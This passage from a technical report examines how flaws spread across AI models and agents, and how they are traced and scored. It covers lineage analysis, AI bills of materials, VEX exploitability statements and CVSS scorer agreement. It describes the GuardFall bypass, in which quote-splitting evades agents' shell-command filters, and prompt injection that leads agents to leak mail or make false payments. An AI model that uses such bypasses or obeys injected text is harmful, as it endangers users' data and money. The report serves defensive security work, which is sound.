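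A model's family only roughly predicts how safely the model will respond. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that refusal tendencies were stable within families across 21 open-weight models, and they attributed this more to developers' post-training than to architecture. But *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared twelve variants of OLMo 3 and found that the Instruct variants gave fewer unsafe answers than the others.

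The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked a small Llama model through five rounds of fine-tuning. Its harmful answers became rarer while its compliance with harmful requests generally rose, so a tester who measured only harmful answers could report that safety had improved, while one who measured only compliance could report that it had declined.

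### How many models share a base

Nobody can calculate how many models descend from a few popular bases using only what publishers declare. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). Publishers can name a model's parent in its description, but they don't have to, and nobody verifies the answer. An earlier survey found that more than 60% of models had no documented parent, so if publishers declared one base as the ancestor of 10% of all models, its true share could be anything from 10% to about 70%.

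Detailed family trees cover much smaller groups. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) traces 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family. This set was used to predict performance and is not a full count. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which descends from the base model, had the most links, so a flaw introduced at that stage could reach many products without being in the base model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) maps 63,000 models and finds that makers of newer generative models overwhelmingly use adapters. Adapters leave the original weights in place, and the attacks in *One Leak Away* worked about as well on models with adapters as on fully fine-tuned ones.

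Declarations can also be wrong. In 2024 a publisher promoted Reflection-70B as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but others compared its weights with those of known models and found that the claims were wrong.

Comparing weights can fill some of the gaps. *Witness Overlap* (2026) infers which of two related models is the parent by comparing them with other members of the family. After 8-bit quantization, it identified the parent correctly 93–97% of the time using one relative, and for all 37 parent-child links using every relative. It can usually detect that a merged model descends from a common root, but it doesn't identify the models that were merged. To identify them, *modelDNA* estimates how much each one contributed.

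*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model has one parent and that no generation is missing. Merged models break the first assumption, and models that companies keep private break the second. Customers also cannot compare weights when their supplier keeps the model on its own servers.

### Shared dependencies, copied code and repeated mistakes

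Software flaws can also reach many products through inference frameworks, the software that loads a model and runs it for other programs. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces one such flaw through these frameworks. Meta's framework for its Llama models accepted messages over a network and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can run code when unpacked. Anyone who could reach the open connection could run commands on the server.

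Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024, but Oligo Security found that developers had copied files containing the dangerous code between projects, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News (2025) lists NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, Modular Max Server, vLLM and SGLang among the frameworks with nearly the same pattern. It also gives two CVSS scores for Meta's original flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

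GuardFall, a weakness that Adversa AI disclosed on 30 June 2026, affects open-source agents that run commands on a user's computer. Many of these agents check each command against a list of dangerous patterns before passing it to Bash, the program that runs it. Ben Simon (2026) explains in *GuardFall* that the filter inspects the raw text, but Bash rewrites it before running the command. For example, Bash ignores a pair of empty quotation marks inside a word, so a filter that looks for the delete command could miss it when quotation marks split its name.

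Adversa AI tested 11 agents and found five classes of bypass. The ten that failed were Hermes, opencode, Goose, Cline, Roo-Code, Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter, OpenHands and SWE-agent (Paganini, 2026, *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*). Only Continue blocked every bypass, which SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) attributes to a check with several components. Together they have about 548,000 GitHub stars, but stars don't measure installations, and one person can star all the agents.

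SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* describes GuardFall as a structural problem rather than a specific bug. The agents all match text against a list, but the reports mention no file that they share, so their developers probably made the same mistake separately, though some may have copied a filter.

| How products come to share a flaw | Example | How to find the others | What a repair requires |
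|---|---|---|---|
| They use the same component | The LangChain flaw described earlier | Check which products include a vulnerable version | One corrected release, which each product has to adopt |
| Their developers copied the code | ShadowMQ | Search for similar code | A separate correction to each copy |
| Their developers made the same mistake | GuardFall, probably | Test each product | A new design for each product |

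Models can fall into either of the first two rows. A hosted model is a shared component, and its developer can retrain it for every customer at once. A fine-tuned model is closer to copied code, because repairing the original doesn't change the product maker's copy. A product with an adapter is in between, because its maker can replace the frozen weights but may have to retrain the adapter to fit them.

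### The same flaw with different permissions

Proof that a product has inherited a flaw doesn't establish how severe the flaw is in that product. The letter sorter described earlier and the payment agent could both inherit a flaw from the same parent model, but only in the payment agent could it cause serious damage. The parent was a file of weights on a public website and had no permissions, so all of the payment agent's permissions came from its deployment. The reasonable worst case is meant to cover uses like the payment agent's, but it can't identify which descendants are used that way.

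Giving an agent more permissions can also outweigh an improvement in the model's resistance to attack. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, injections tuned to one task worked 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on Qwen3-32B. If a company switched to the larger model but also gave its agent new tools, the expected loss from each of these attacks would rise if a successful one could do more than about 2.5 times as much damage as before.

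The severity of GuardFall also depends on what the agent is permitted to do. The affected agents normally run commands with all of the user's permissions, which may give them access to passwords for cloud services. Running the agents in an isolated sandbox would remove most of that danger.

### Concentration of risk

Tan and colleagues warn that a widely used base model creates a shared attack surface, because an attacker who studies one public file may be able to threaten many independent products, including some that don't exist yet. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a mail assistant, and each has a 1% chance this year of an attack that costs it £10,000. The expected total loss is £100,000, whether the companies share a weakness or have separate ones.

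If the assistants are independent of one another, about ten companies will suffer an attack, and the chance that 30 or more do is below one in a million. If every assistant depends on one model and a single flaw exposes them all, there is a 99% chance that no company loses anything and a 1% chance that together they lose £10 million. Each company faces the same risk in both cases, so its own assistant would get the same score. The difference matters to insurers, regulators, the model's developer and anyone who has to find incident-response teams for 1,000 companies in the same week.

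None of the main scoring systems discussed so far measures how many products share a flaw. FIRST excludes the number of affected customers from CVSS, and the CVSS Supplemental metric Automatable doesn't record how many products an attack would work on. The ten factors in AIVSS describe a single agent. Assessors using CISA's version of SSVC rate how much a system matters to the public's well-being, so they could take wide use into account, but they don't rate how many products share the cause. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal may come closest, because it grades jailbreaks partly by how widely they work, but it covers only jailbreaks.

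A developer could publish the number of products known to be affected next to a flaw's severity score. This count would be a useful minimum for a framework, but it could be far too low for an open-weight model because many derived models have no documented parent.

Using models from different families would spread the risk, but how much it helps depends on the attack. Injections tuned on Qwen3-4B almost never worked on GPT-5, while attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5 worked on most other models at least 10% of the time. Two coding agents with unrelated models could still both be vulnerable to GuardFall if they filter commands the same way.

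## Tracing an inherited flaw to the products it affects

When a flaw in a shared model or framework becomes public, the maker of each product that might use it has to find out whether the product contains the flawed component and whether an attacker could exploit the flaw there. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product, helps the maker check for the component. To report whether the flaw is exploitable, the maker can publish an exploitability statement, which records whether a known flaw affects the product and why.

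### What an AI bill of materials records

An ordinary software bill of materials lists a product's components, their versions and how they depend on one another. A model needs a longer entry because it may inherit a flaw from an earlier model or from its training data. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of recommended elements in May. The elements cover the whole system, its models, datasets and infrastructure, and its security measures.

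The maker of the mail assistant might describe its model like this (the names are invented):

| Field | Example entry | How it helps to trace a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Machine-learning model | Separates the model from ordinary software |
| Name and version | Example-Mail-7B, version 2.1 | Matches advisories that name a release |
| Package URL | pkg:huggingface/example/mail-7b@2.1 | Gives scanners a standard identifier to search for |
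| Weight hash | SHA-256, 4c1e…90ab | Shows whether two products run exactly the same weights |
| Base model | Example-Base-7B, version 3.0 | Leads to flaws in the parent model |
| Adapter | Example-Replies, version 1.4 | Identifies weights added after the base model |
| Datasets | 20,000 customer emails, private | Shows whether known poisoned data went into the model |
| Intended use | Summarising and answering email | Helps an assessor choose a reasonable worst case |

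A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. A 4-bit copy of a vulnerable model therefore has a new hash, though it may well have the same flaw. The base-model field is more useful for tracing inherited flaws. The G7 list includes the base model in a general description of the model, alongside its capabilities and limitations, so software might have to search through text to find it. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) propose a separate field for a model's lineage, but warn that it is hard to fill in precisely for merged or heavily retrained models.

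### CycloneDX, SPDX and the official guidance

Most software bills of materials use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX, and both can describe models. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Suriyawongkul, Bennet and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers and companies extended SPDX to cover datasets and repeated rounds of training.

| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who maintains it | OWASP and the standards body Ecma International | The Linux Foundation |
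| Model | A component with a model card, which describes its purpose, training and limits | An AI package with its own set of fields |
| Datasets | Components, or entries in the model card | Separate packages, linked to the model by relationships such as "trained on" |
| Base model | An ancestor in the component's history | A separate package, linked by an ancestor relationship |

Either format could hold the example entry, and the choice between them matters less than whether anyone fills in the fields. SPDX makes a long chain of models and datasets easier to follow because each link has its own record, while CycloneDX keeps more of the information in one place.

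CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published with partner agencies in July 2026, applies to all software, including AI, but adds no fields for models and refers readers to the G7 list for those. It does require whoever prepares a bill to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. Information about models will often be missing, because many developers of the largest commercial models treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to Friedman and Leiserson. A product maker who rents two such models can't tell from the models' bills whether they share a parent model.

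The G7 elements are not mandatory, and Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum. They also think some elements, such as security controls, are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. OWASP has concentrated instead on tools such as its AIBOM Generator, which produces a CycloneDX bill of materials for a model on Hugging Face and scores the bill's completeness.

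### Exploitability statements

Exploitability statements, also called VEX, correct the false alarms that arise when a product contains a vulnerable component but never uses the faulty part. Under CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), a statement gives one of four statuses for one flaw in one or more products:

| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
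|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Customers do not need to do anything about the flaw | A standard justification or a written explanation |
| Affected | Customers should act | A description of what to do |
| Fixed | The listed version contains a fix | Nothing |
| Under investigation | The author has not reached a conclusion | Nothing, but a final status should follow |

A product has no default status, so a customer can't assume it is safe just because nobody has published a statement about it. Most suppliers decide whether to publish one on business grounds, according to CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023).

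The examples below are from CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), which explains the five standard justifications for "not affected".

| Justification | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't contain the vulnerable component | A product without Java code can't have the flaw in Log4j, a Java library |
| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there, but the faulty code isn't | The compiler removed the faulty function |
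| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The faulty code is there, but the product never runs it | A program used the OpenSSL library only for random numbers, so the Heartbleed flaw didn't affect it |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The product runs the code, but an attacker would need a second flaw to exploit it | The function accepts only a value fixed in the program |
| Inline mitigations already exist | Built-in protection blocks every known attack, and neither attackers nor users can disable it | A device's firewall blocks the vulnerable connection, and users can't change its settings |

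DevGuard, a vulnerability-management tool, tells its users to work through the justifications in order because the earlier ones are stronger and easier to verify.

Three formats are common. CSAF is for full security advisories and can describe complicated product families. OpenVEX is much lighter, identifies products mainly by package URL and keeps statements separate from the bill of materials. CycloneDX can hold the statements and the bill of materials in one file, but uses its own labels for statuses and justifications. For example, DevGuard exports a false-positive decision as "known_not_affected" in CSAF, "not_affected" in OpenVEX and "false_positive" in CycloneDX. Software that searches all three for the same label would miss some statements.

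### One framework bug in two products

The LangChain flaw described earlier shows how the two records work together. Suppose two mail assistants, A and B, both use LangChain 1.2.0 and read email from strangers. A uses the vulnerable version 1 of astream_events, and B uses version 2.

1. LangChain's developers publish the flaw as CVE-2025-68664, with a list of affected versions and a repaired release.
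2. Both makers search their bills of materials and find LangChain 1.2.0. At this point the two products look equally vulnerable.
3. Both makers publish the status "under investigation".
4. Each maker checks its code for the vulnerable uses listed in the advisory. A's maker finds one, and B's maker finds none.
5. Both makers publish their conclusions.
6. A's maker releases a version with the repaired LangChain and publishes the status "fixed" for it. The old version is still "affected".

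| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | CVE-2025-68664 | CVE-2025-68664 |
| Component | LangChain 1.2.0, affected | LangChain 1.2.0, affected |
| Product status | Affected | Not affected |
| Action or justification | Install the next update; until then, stop LangChain from loading secrets from the environment | Vulnerable code not in execute path |

CISA says VEX is commonly used for this combination, an affected component in an unaffected product. B's maker still has to be careful, because CISA warns that an attacker may be able to divert a program from its usual path. The statement should also name the version of B that the maker checked, because the next version may call the faulty code if it stores message history with LangChain.

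Some of this work can be automated. Govulncheck, a tool for programs written in Go, can produce an OpenVEX statement with the status "not affected" if it finds that a program doesn't call the vulnerable code. The LangChain flaw is in Python code, so B's maker would need a different tool or a manual check.

Neither statement gives the severity of the flaw. DefectDojo, another vulnerability-management tool, imports every "affected" statement as Medium so that a filter that excludes minor problems doesn't hide it. The flaw in Assistant A would appear as Medium even though the published score for the LangChain flaw is 9.3. A's maker could avoid this by publishing a CVSS vector for its own product with the statement.

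### A base-model weakness in the three products

Now suppose that the developer of the base model in the chat window, the mail assistant and the payment agent announces its prompt-injection weakness. The lack of a CVE identifier wouldn't prevent anyone from publishing a statement, because CISA allows authors to create their own identifiers. The justifications are a bigger problem:

| Justification | Does it hold for the three products? |
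|---|---|
| Component not present | No, all three use the model |
| Vulnerable code not present | No, the weakness is not a separate piece of code that a maker could leave out |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | No, every request runs the weights |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | No, strangers can write the brochures, emails and invoices |
| Inline mitigations already exist | Only for harms that the product's design makes impossible |

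A maker that rents the model from its developer would mislead customers by choosing "component not present". Although the weights are on someone else's server, the product still depends on the model for every answer.

The statement "Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary" might hold for the earlier assistant that reads only trusted staff's documents, if an attacker would first have to break into an employee's account, which would count as a second flaw.

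Whether "inline mitigations" holds depends on how the developer describes the flaw:

| The flaw as described | Chat window | Mail assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text can change the model's answers | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Hidden text can send private data to an attacker | Not affected, if it can't load outside images or show links | Affected | Affected |
| Hidden text can make false payments | Not affected | Not affected | Affected |

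A maker can therefore cite a missing tool when the statement covers one specific harm, but not when it covers the model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions. Even then, the standard justification is an awkward fit, because CISA defines it in terms of built-in protections and the chat window just has no way to pay. The maker could leave out the standard justification and explain the missing tool in words, which CISA also allows. A person would find this clearer, but software that sorts statements by justification couldn't use it.

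A missing permission can support "not affected" only if customers can't grant it. If the mail assistant comes with sending turned off but customers can turn it on, the maker should mark it "affected" and tell them to leave sending off. CycloneDX has a label for this situation, "requires_configuration", but CISA's list doesn't include it. An operator that has blocked sending on its mail server can write a statement for its own installation, since the author doesn't have to be the supplier.

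Filters and human approval do not meet CISA's standard, which requires protections to block all known attacks. A filter that stops 99% of hidden instructions doesn't qualify, and neither does an approval step if reviewers sometimes accept harmful requests. These defences may still justify a lower CVSS score, but the product's status should stay "affected".

The status "fixed" is also hard to apply to a model. If retraining reduces the success rate of attacks from 20% to 1%, the model is much safer but still has the weakness, and CISA has no status for a partial fix. The developer could claim only that a particular attack no longer works and publish the number of tests that support the claim.

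Even an accurate status doesn't show how severe the flaw is in a product. Under the broadest description in the table, the chat window and the payment agent are both "affected", although their CVSS scores are 5.1 and 9.9 respectively.

### Permissions, tools and hosted models

To calculate those scores, an assessor needs to know which tools the model can call, what the tools may do and when a person has to approve an action. The G7 list covers some of this indirectly, since a maker can mention outside services under "system data flow" and access controls under "security controls", but no element records what each tool may read or change. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding a separate element for autonomy and accepted that it could help people assess the impact of a compromise. It decided against adding one, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently.

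A bill of materials also doesn't change when an operator gives an existing product more access. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, call such changes "authority drift". For example, a company could connect its mail assistant to the finance department's mailbox without changing the model or any software. The old bill would still be accurate, but the theft of a message could do much more damage.

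Dutta and Moharir propose an additional record for agents that refers to the existing bills and adds the agent's tools, permissions, credentials, memory, autonomy, approval rules and logs. For the mail assistant, it might state that the agent can read one mailbox, send to any address without approval and remember nothing between sessions. An assessor could use these facts directly in CVSS, since the agent's ability to read the mailbox and send to any address affects the confidentiality impact, and the lack of approval affects User Interaction.

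They compared their format with existing ones on 16 kinds of information. Theirs scored 14, while software, AI and machine-learning bills of materials scored between 1 and 2. The comparison favors their format because 13 of the 16 are features of agents that the older formats were not meant to describe. It also gives AI bills no credit for recording autonomy, although OWASP's generator checks for an autonomy field.

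Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in their format, then made 33 changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software found and correctly classified all 33. A company could therefore check for such changes automatically before installing an update, as long as someone has recorded them. If an administrator widens a password's access without updating the record, the software won't detect the change.

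Other proposals collect the information in different ways:

- *AgentFlow* (2026) analyses an agent's source code to work out which tools it can call and which resources those tools can reach. This reduces the reliance on declarations, but source code may not show which credentials a customer will supply.
- *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) deals with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to link models to outside services. Its proposed bill records each tool's description, dangerous parameters and approval steps.
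- *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a sample entry for a file tool that may read one folder and write to another. The proposal has no software behind it yet.

A hosted model may change without notice, and the product maker usually can't calculate a hash of weights on another company's server, so a bill of materials might list a model that the product stopped using last week. CISA asks for a new bill with every software update, but acknowledges that this could overwhelm suppliers and customers when cloud software changes often. It suggests that customers could instead retrieve a current snapshot from the supplier automatically. For a model, this would work only if the developer gave every release its own version number. Until then, the maker could at least record the date it last tested the model.

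Friedman and Leiserson don't expect a bill of materials to solve these problems. Some agents start up for a single task, get temporary access to tools and then shut down, so a fixed list can't show what they were able to do at a given moment. Logs and monitoring would have to supply that information.

### How complete the records are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used OWASP's generator to produce AI bills of materials for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The bills scored an average of 54.3 out of 100 for completeness, and the highest score was 68.7.

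| Information | Share of bills that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Autonomy | 0% |

The average score makes the bills look better than they are, because 20 of the 100 points are for required fields, such as the bill's own serial number, which every bill had. Descriptions show another weakness of the score. Nearly every bill had one, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

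But the zeros probably make publishers look worse than they are. Meta's pages for its Llama models, for example, have a section on intended use, so the zero suggests the generator failed to find such sections. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limits may have affected which fields appeared. Those limits are less likely to explain the missing datasets, since the generator did find datasets for 38,542 models.

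Technical limitations appeared in 49% of the bills for models whose pages listed both a research paper and a dataset, compared with 7% of the bills for models whose pages listed neither. A product maker choosing between two similar models could treat a listed paper and dataset as a rough sign that the publisher documents its work more carefully.

The study measured whether fields were filled in, not whether the entries were true. Its results also don't cover the parent model or the weight hash, so a bill could score highly and still do little to help trace an inherited flaw. As the previous section described, many publishers don't declare a parent, and some declarations are wrong.

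There is less evidence about how many companies use these records. Friedman and Leiserson say practical use is still at an early stage, though several security companies sell AI bills of materials and more than one major contractor claims to produce them internally. The Hugging Face figures don't measure adoption, because the researchers generated the bills themselves.

### Legal duties

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation, as CISA notes. As adopted, this requirement applies from 11 December 2027. The bill of materials would help customers trace a flaw like the one in LangChain only if the manufacturer shared it or checked it for them.

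Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems that covers much of the same information as an AI bill of materials, including software components, training data and where the data came from. The Act does not require a bill of materials by name. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the G7's voluntary list could help companies meet some of their obligations under the Act. An ordinary mail assistant or invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its maker would not have to prepare the Annex IV documentation.

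## Studies of whether scorers agree

A bill of materials can show which model and tools a product contains, but someone still has to turn those facts into metric values. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5. Researchers have measured how common such differences are, mostly for ordinary software and under CVSS 3.0 or 3.1. None of the studies below had several people score the same AI agent or tested agreement under CVSS 4.0.

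### How consistently people score

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant scored four flaws from a set of eight after reading descriptions of them. The researchers measured agreement on three metrics: Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, which comes from the older version of CVSS. They used Finn's coefficient, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and about 0 if the answers are as scattered as random choices.

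| Flaw | Metric | Answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web content opened in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | 70% Network, 30% Local | 0.33 |
| Malicious document opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 |
| Interception of network traffic | Attack Vector | 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | 0.75 |
| Hostile script in a link the victim clicks | User Interaction | 76% Required | 0.25 |
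| Hostile script stored on a website | User Interaction | 58% Required | 0.02 |
| Five of the eight flaws | Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 0.04–0.08 |

The coefficient for intercepted traffic is high because Adjacent is next to Network on the scale, so the formula treats the disagreement as small.

Scoring the mail assistant involved similar questions about Attack Vector and User Interaction, and changing the User Interaction value alone could raise its score from 7.1 to 8.8. But the participants rated conventional software, so we can't use their percentages to predict how people would split over how to score an agent.

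Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity rating of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Years of experience with CVSS had no detectable effect on how often people chose the officially correct values. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but 30% of the participants had never read it.

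Wunder and colleagues tested these three metrics because they depend least on how the software is installed. In their comments, participants complained about missing context 20 times for the three metrics and 67 times for the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability. An agent's permissions mostly affect those impacts, so the survey leaves out the part of the score where deployment matters most.

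### The National Vulnerability Database and the submitters

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's scores with those of the organisations that submit CVE records. The two scores differed for about 61% of the roughly 44,000 flaws that both had scored by January 2025. This probably overstates the disagreement, because NVD analysts told the researchers that leaving a submitter's score alone can mean they agree with it.

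If a missing NVD score counts as agreement, 48% of submitters differed from the NVD on at least one metric for their typical flaw. For flaws from February 2025 to March 2026, the figure was 16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better descriptions may explain the drop. Some of it could also come from records the NVD had not yet assessed, which count as agreement.

Scorers disagreed most on Attack Complexity, User Interaction and the impacts. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that vendors who disagree with the NVD tend to score about 1.2 points higher. But that is the difference between vendors and other submitters, and once the regression's constant is added, a vendor's predicted score is slightly below the NVD's. The study therefore doesn't settle whether vendors understate the severity of flaws in their own products.

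The NVD also publishes its own comparisons. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 10/09/2025* (2025) covers 40 flaws scored by GitHub, which also scored the PyTorch and LangChain flaws. The two bodies chose the same value for 238 of 320 metrics, or 74.4%, so they differed on about two of the eight metrics per flaw. These are three of the flaws, with scores calculated from the published values:

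| Flaw | Metrics that differ | GitHub | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-52523 | 5 | 4.6 (Medium) | 6.5 (Medium) |
| CVE-2025-46817 | 3 | 7.0 (High) | 9.8 (Critical) |
| CVE-2025-58759 | 1 | 5.1 (Medium) | 6.5 (Medium) |

The last flaw is in a software library. GitHub chose Local for its attack vector. The NVD applied FIRST's rule about reasonable worst cases and chose Network, because it was unclear whether products might use the library over a network. This one assumption about deployment accounts for the whole 1.4-point difference between their scores.

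Scorers can disagree about a flaw and both be right if they have different products in mind. Submitters told Zhang and colleagues that a Linux distributor may turn on a protection that the original software lacks, which makes a flaw harder to exploit in the distributor's version. An average of the two scores might not describe either product.

### Language models as scorers

Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, gave six language models the written descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and asked for the CVSS 3.1 metrics. They left out the CVE identifiers, because a model that saw the identifier could recall the published vector instead of working it out. GPT-5 did best overall. The table compares it with a baseline that always chooses the most common value:

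| Metric | GPT-5 correct | Baseline correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack Complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Privileges Required | 72% | 50% |
| User Interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

Availability and Privileges Required were the hardest to infer. Descriptions often omit which account an attacker needs, how the product is configured, or what happens to the service after an attack. Attack Complexity looks easy to infer only because most flaws are rated Low, and GPT-5 barely beat the baseline on it.

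GPT-5 averaged 79% accuracy per metric, but a vector is correct only if all eight metrics are. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight right about 15% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since errors tend to occur together.

All six models gave the wrong Availability value for the same 28.7% of flaws, and combining their answers improved average accuracy by only about one percentage point. The descriptions may lack the necessary facts, or the published values may be debatable. The test counts an answer as correct if it matches the published score, so a model can be marked wrong for disagreeing with a submitter's mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that an older automated scorer's accuracy on User Interaction fell by about 40% when they tested it on another organisation's scores.

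Scorers can get severity wrong even with longer reports. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 full reports from Huntr, which pays people to find flaws in AI software. With prompting alone, the best models chose the right severity band for 49.6% of reports, while always answering Medium would have been right for 39.2%. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are far behind current ones, so the percentages are out of date.

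When a report left out a fact, the models often scored the flaw as if the worst case were true. Feng and colleagues treat this as an error, yet NVD staff do the same when a supplier withholds details. A company that uses a model to score flaws should therefore tell it how to score missing facts.

They also tried a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. One described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. The model scored it 6.1 because an attacker might use the change to take over the account, although the reporter had not claimed this. The score fell to 4.2 when a restructured report separated the observed effect from the reporter's claims. Huntr had published a score of 8.1 and the NVD 3.5, so no score could have matched both.

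### Code context and deployment context

In *CoSA*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an automated scorer more of the program's code. Their system starts from the vulnerable function and uses a language model to find how the rest of the program reaches that function and what the function affects. A smaller model then predicts the metrics from summaries of this evidence.

The extra code raised accuracy on severity bands from 41.3% to 47.2%. This is a gain of about six percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 14.4%. The dataset's 6,816 labels appear to cover 852 flaws with eight metrics each, and each test used about a tenth of the flaws. The gain is therefore about five more correct answers in a test of roughly 84 flaws, a difference that could be due to chance.

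When the system was given extra code, its predictions of User Interaction improved from 76.6% to 79.4%, but those of Attack Vector fell from 73.4% to 67.9%. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of judging Attack Vector with a flaw in an image library. The vulnerable function decodes GIF files already in memory, and its code doesn't show where they came from. Another function has an option to skip a security check on downloads, which suggests that images can arrive over the internet and supports the NVD's choice of Network as the Attack Vector.

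Even an agent's complete code would not show how a customer has deployed it, and Jiang and colleagues leave deployment settings and permissions defined outside the code to future work. To test whether deployment context helps, researchers could give some assessors only a description of the flaw and also tell others which tools, credentials and approval rules the agent has. If the information helps, assessors scoring the same deployment should agree more often, and scores for different deployments should differ more.

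### Attacks on language models without a fixed deployment

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) is an early study of 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven groups such as prompt injection and poisoning. Three language models scored the attacks under four methods, including CVSS and SSVC, and the researchers averaged the answers and checked the reasoning. Scores varied little from one attack to another, and the researchers concluded that many of the existing metrics suit such attacks poorly.

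That conclusion may be right, but the low variation could have other causes. Averaging the answers of three models can hide differences between attacks. The researchers also took the attacks from research papers and grouped them by technique, not by product. Prompt injection alone scored from 5.1 to 9.9 across the three example products, so an assessor who imagines a similar chatbot for every attack will probably give similar scores under any method.

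Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their approach on nine known flaws. The models reproduced the published CVSS vector for seven flaws but matched all the published SSVC answers for only one. The flaws were old and public, so the models may have memorized some of the vectors.

The comparison of CVSS with OWASP's risk rating in *LLM in the Middle* also depends on the researchers' assumptions about deployments. Their review of 198 papers distinguishes chatbots, applications and agents, and considers choices such as where prompts come from and which resources the model can reach. It assigns each threat a single severity level and separately lists the deployments it applies to, so the level can't show how much worse a threat becomes when a chatbot gains a payment tool.

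### How many people adjust the score

There is little evidence on how many customers correct the vendor's score for their own deployment. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 55% of participants used the optional scores at work, and 70% wanted to adapt the Base score with at least one of them. The optional scores include both the Temporal and Environmental scores, so the share who used the Environmental score could be well below 55%.

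The figure counts individual volunteers rather than organisations, and they answered in the winter of 2020–21. Public databases can't supply the missing data on organisations, because companies usually keep their Environmental scores private. But if many operators use only the Base score, a vendor's choice of worst case matters more than the design of CVSS implies. The typical assessment in the survey took five minutes, which leaves little time to check an agent's permissions.

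### When agreement is misleading

Most scorers can agree on the wrong value. For the two hostile-script flaws in the survey, FIRST's examples support scoring Scope as Changed, but about 60% of participants chose Unchanged. A similar share chose Unchanged for flaws where it was correct, so many may have been answering from habit.

Scorers may also agree because one has copied the other. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of disagreement were about eight times as high when the submitter published its score before the NVD as when the NVD published first. The difference was smaller for vendors. If submitters sometimes adopt an existing NVD score, a matching score is not an independent check.

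Even identical scores can hide a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. They asked two analysts who had carried out the attack to score it, and compared the result with four published vectors, three of them from the Linux distributors SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical. The vectors differ on only two metrics, and the CVSS 3.1 formula gives these scores:

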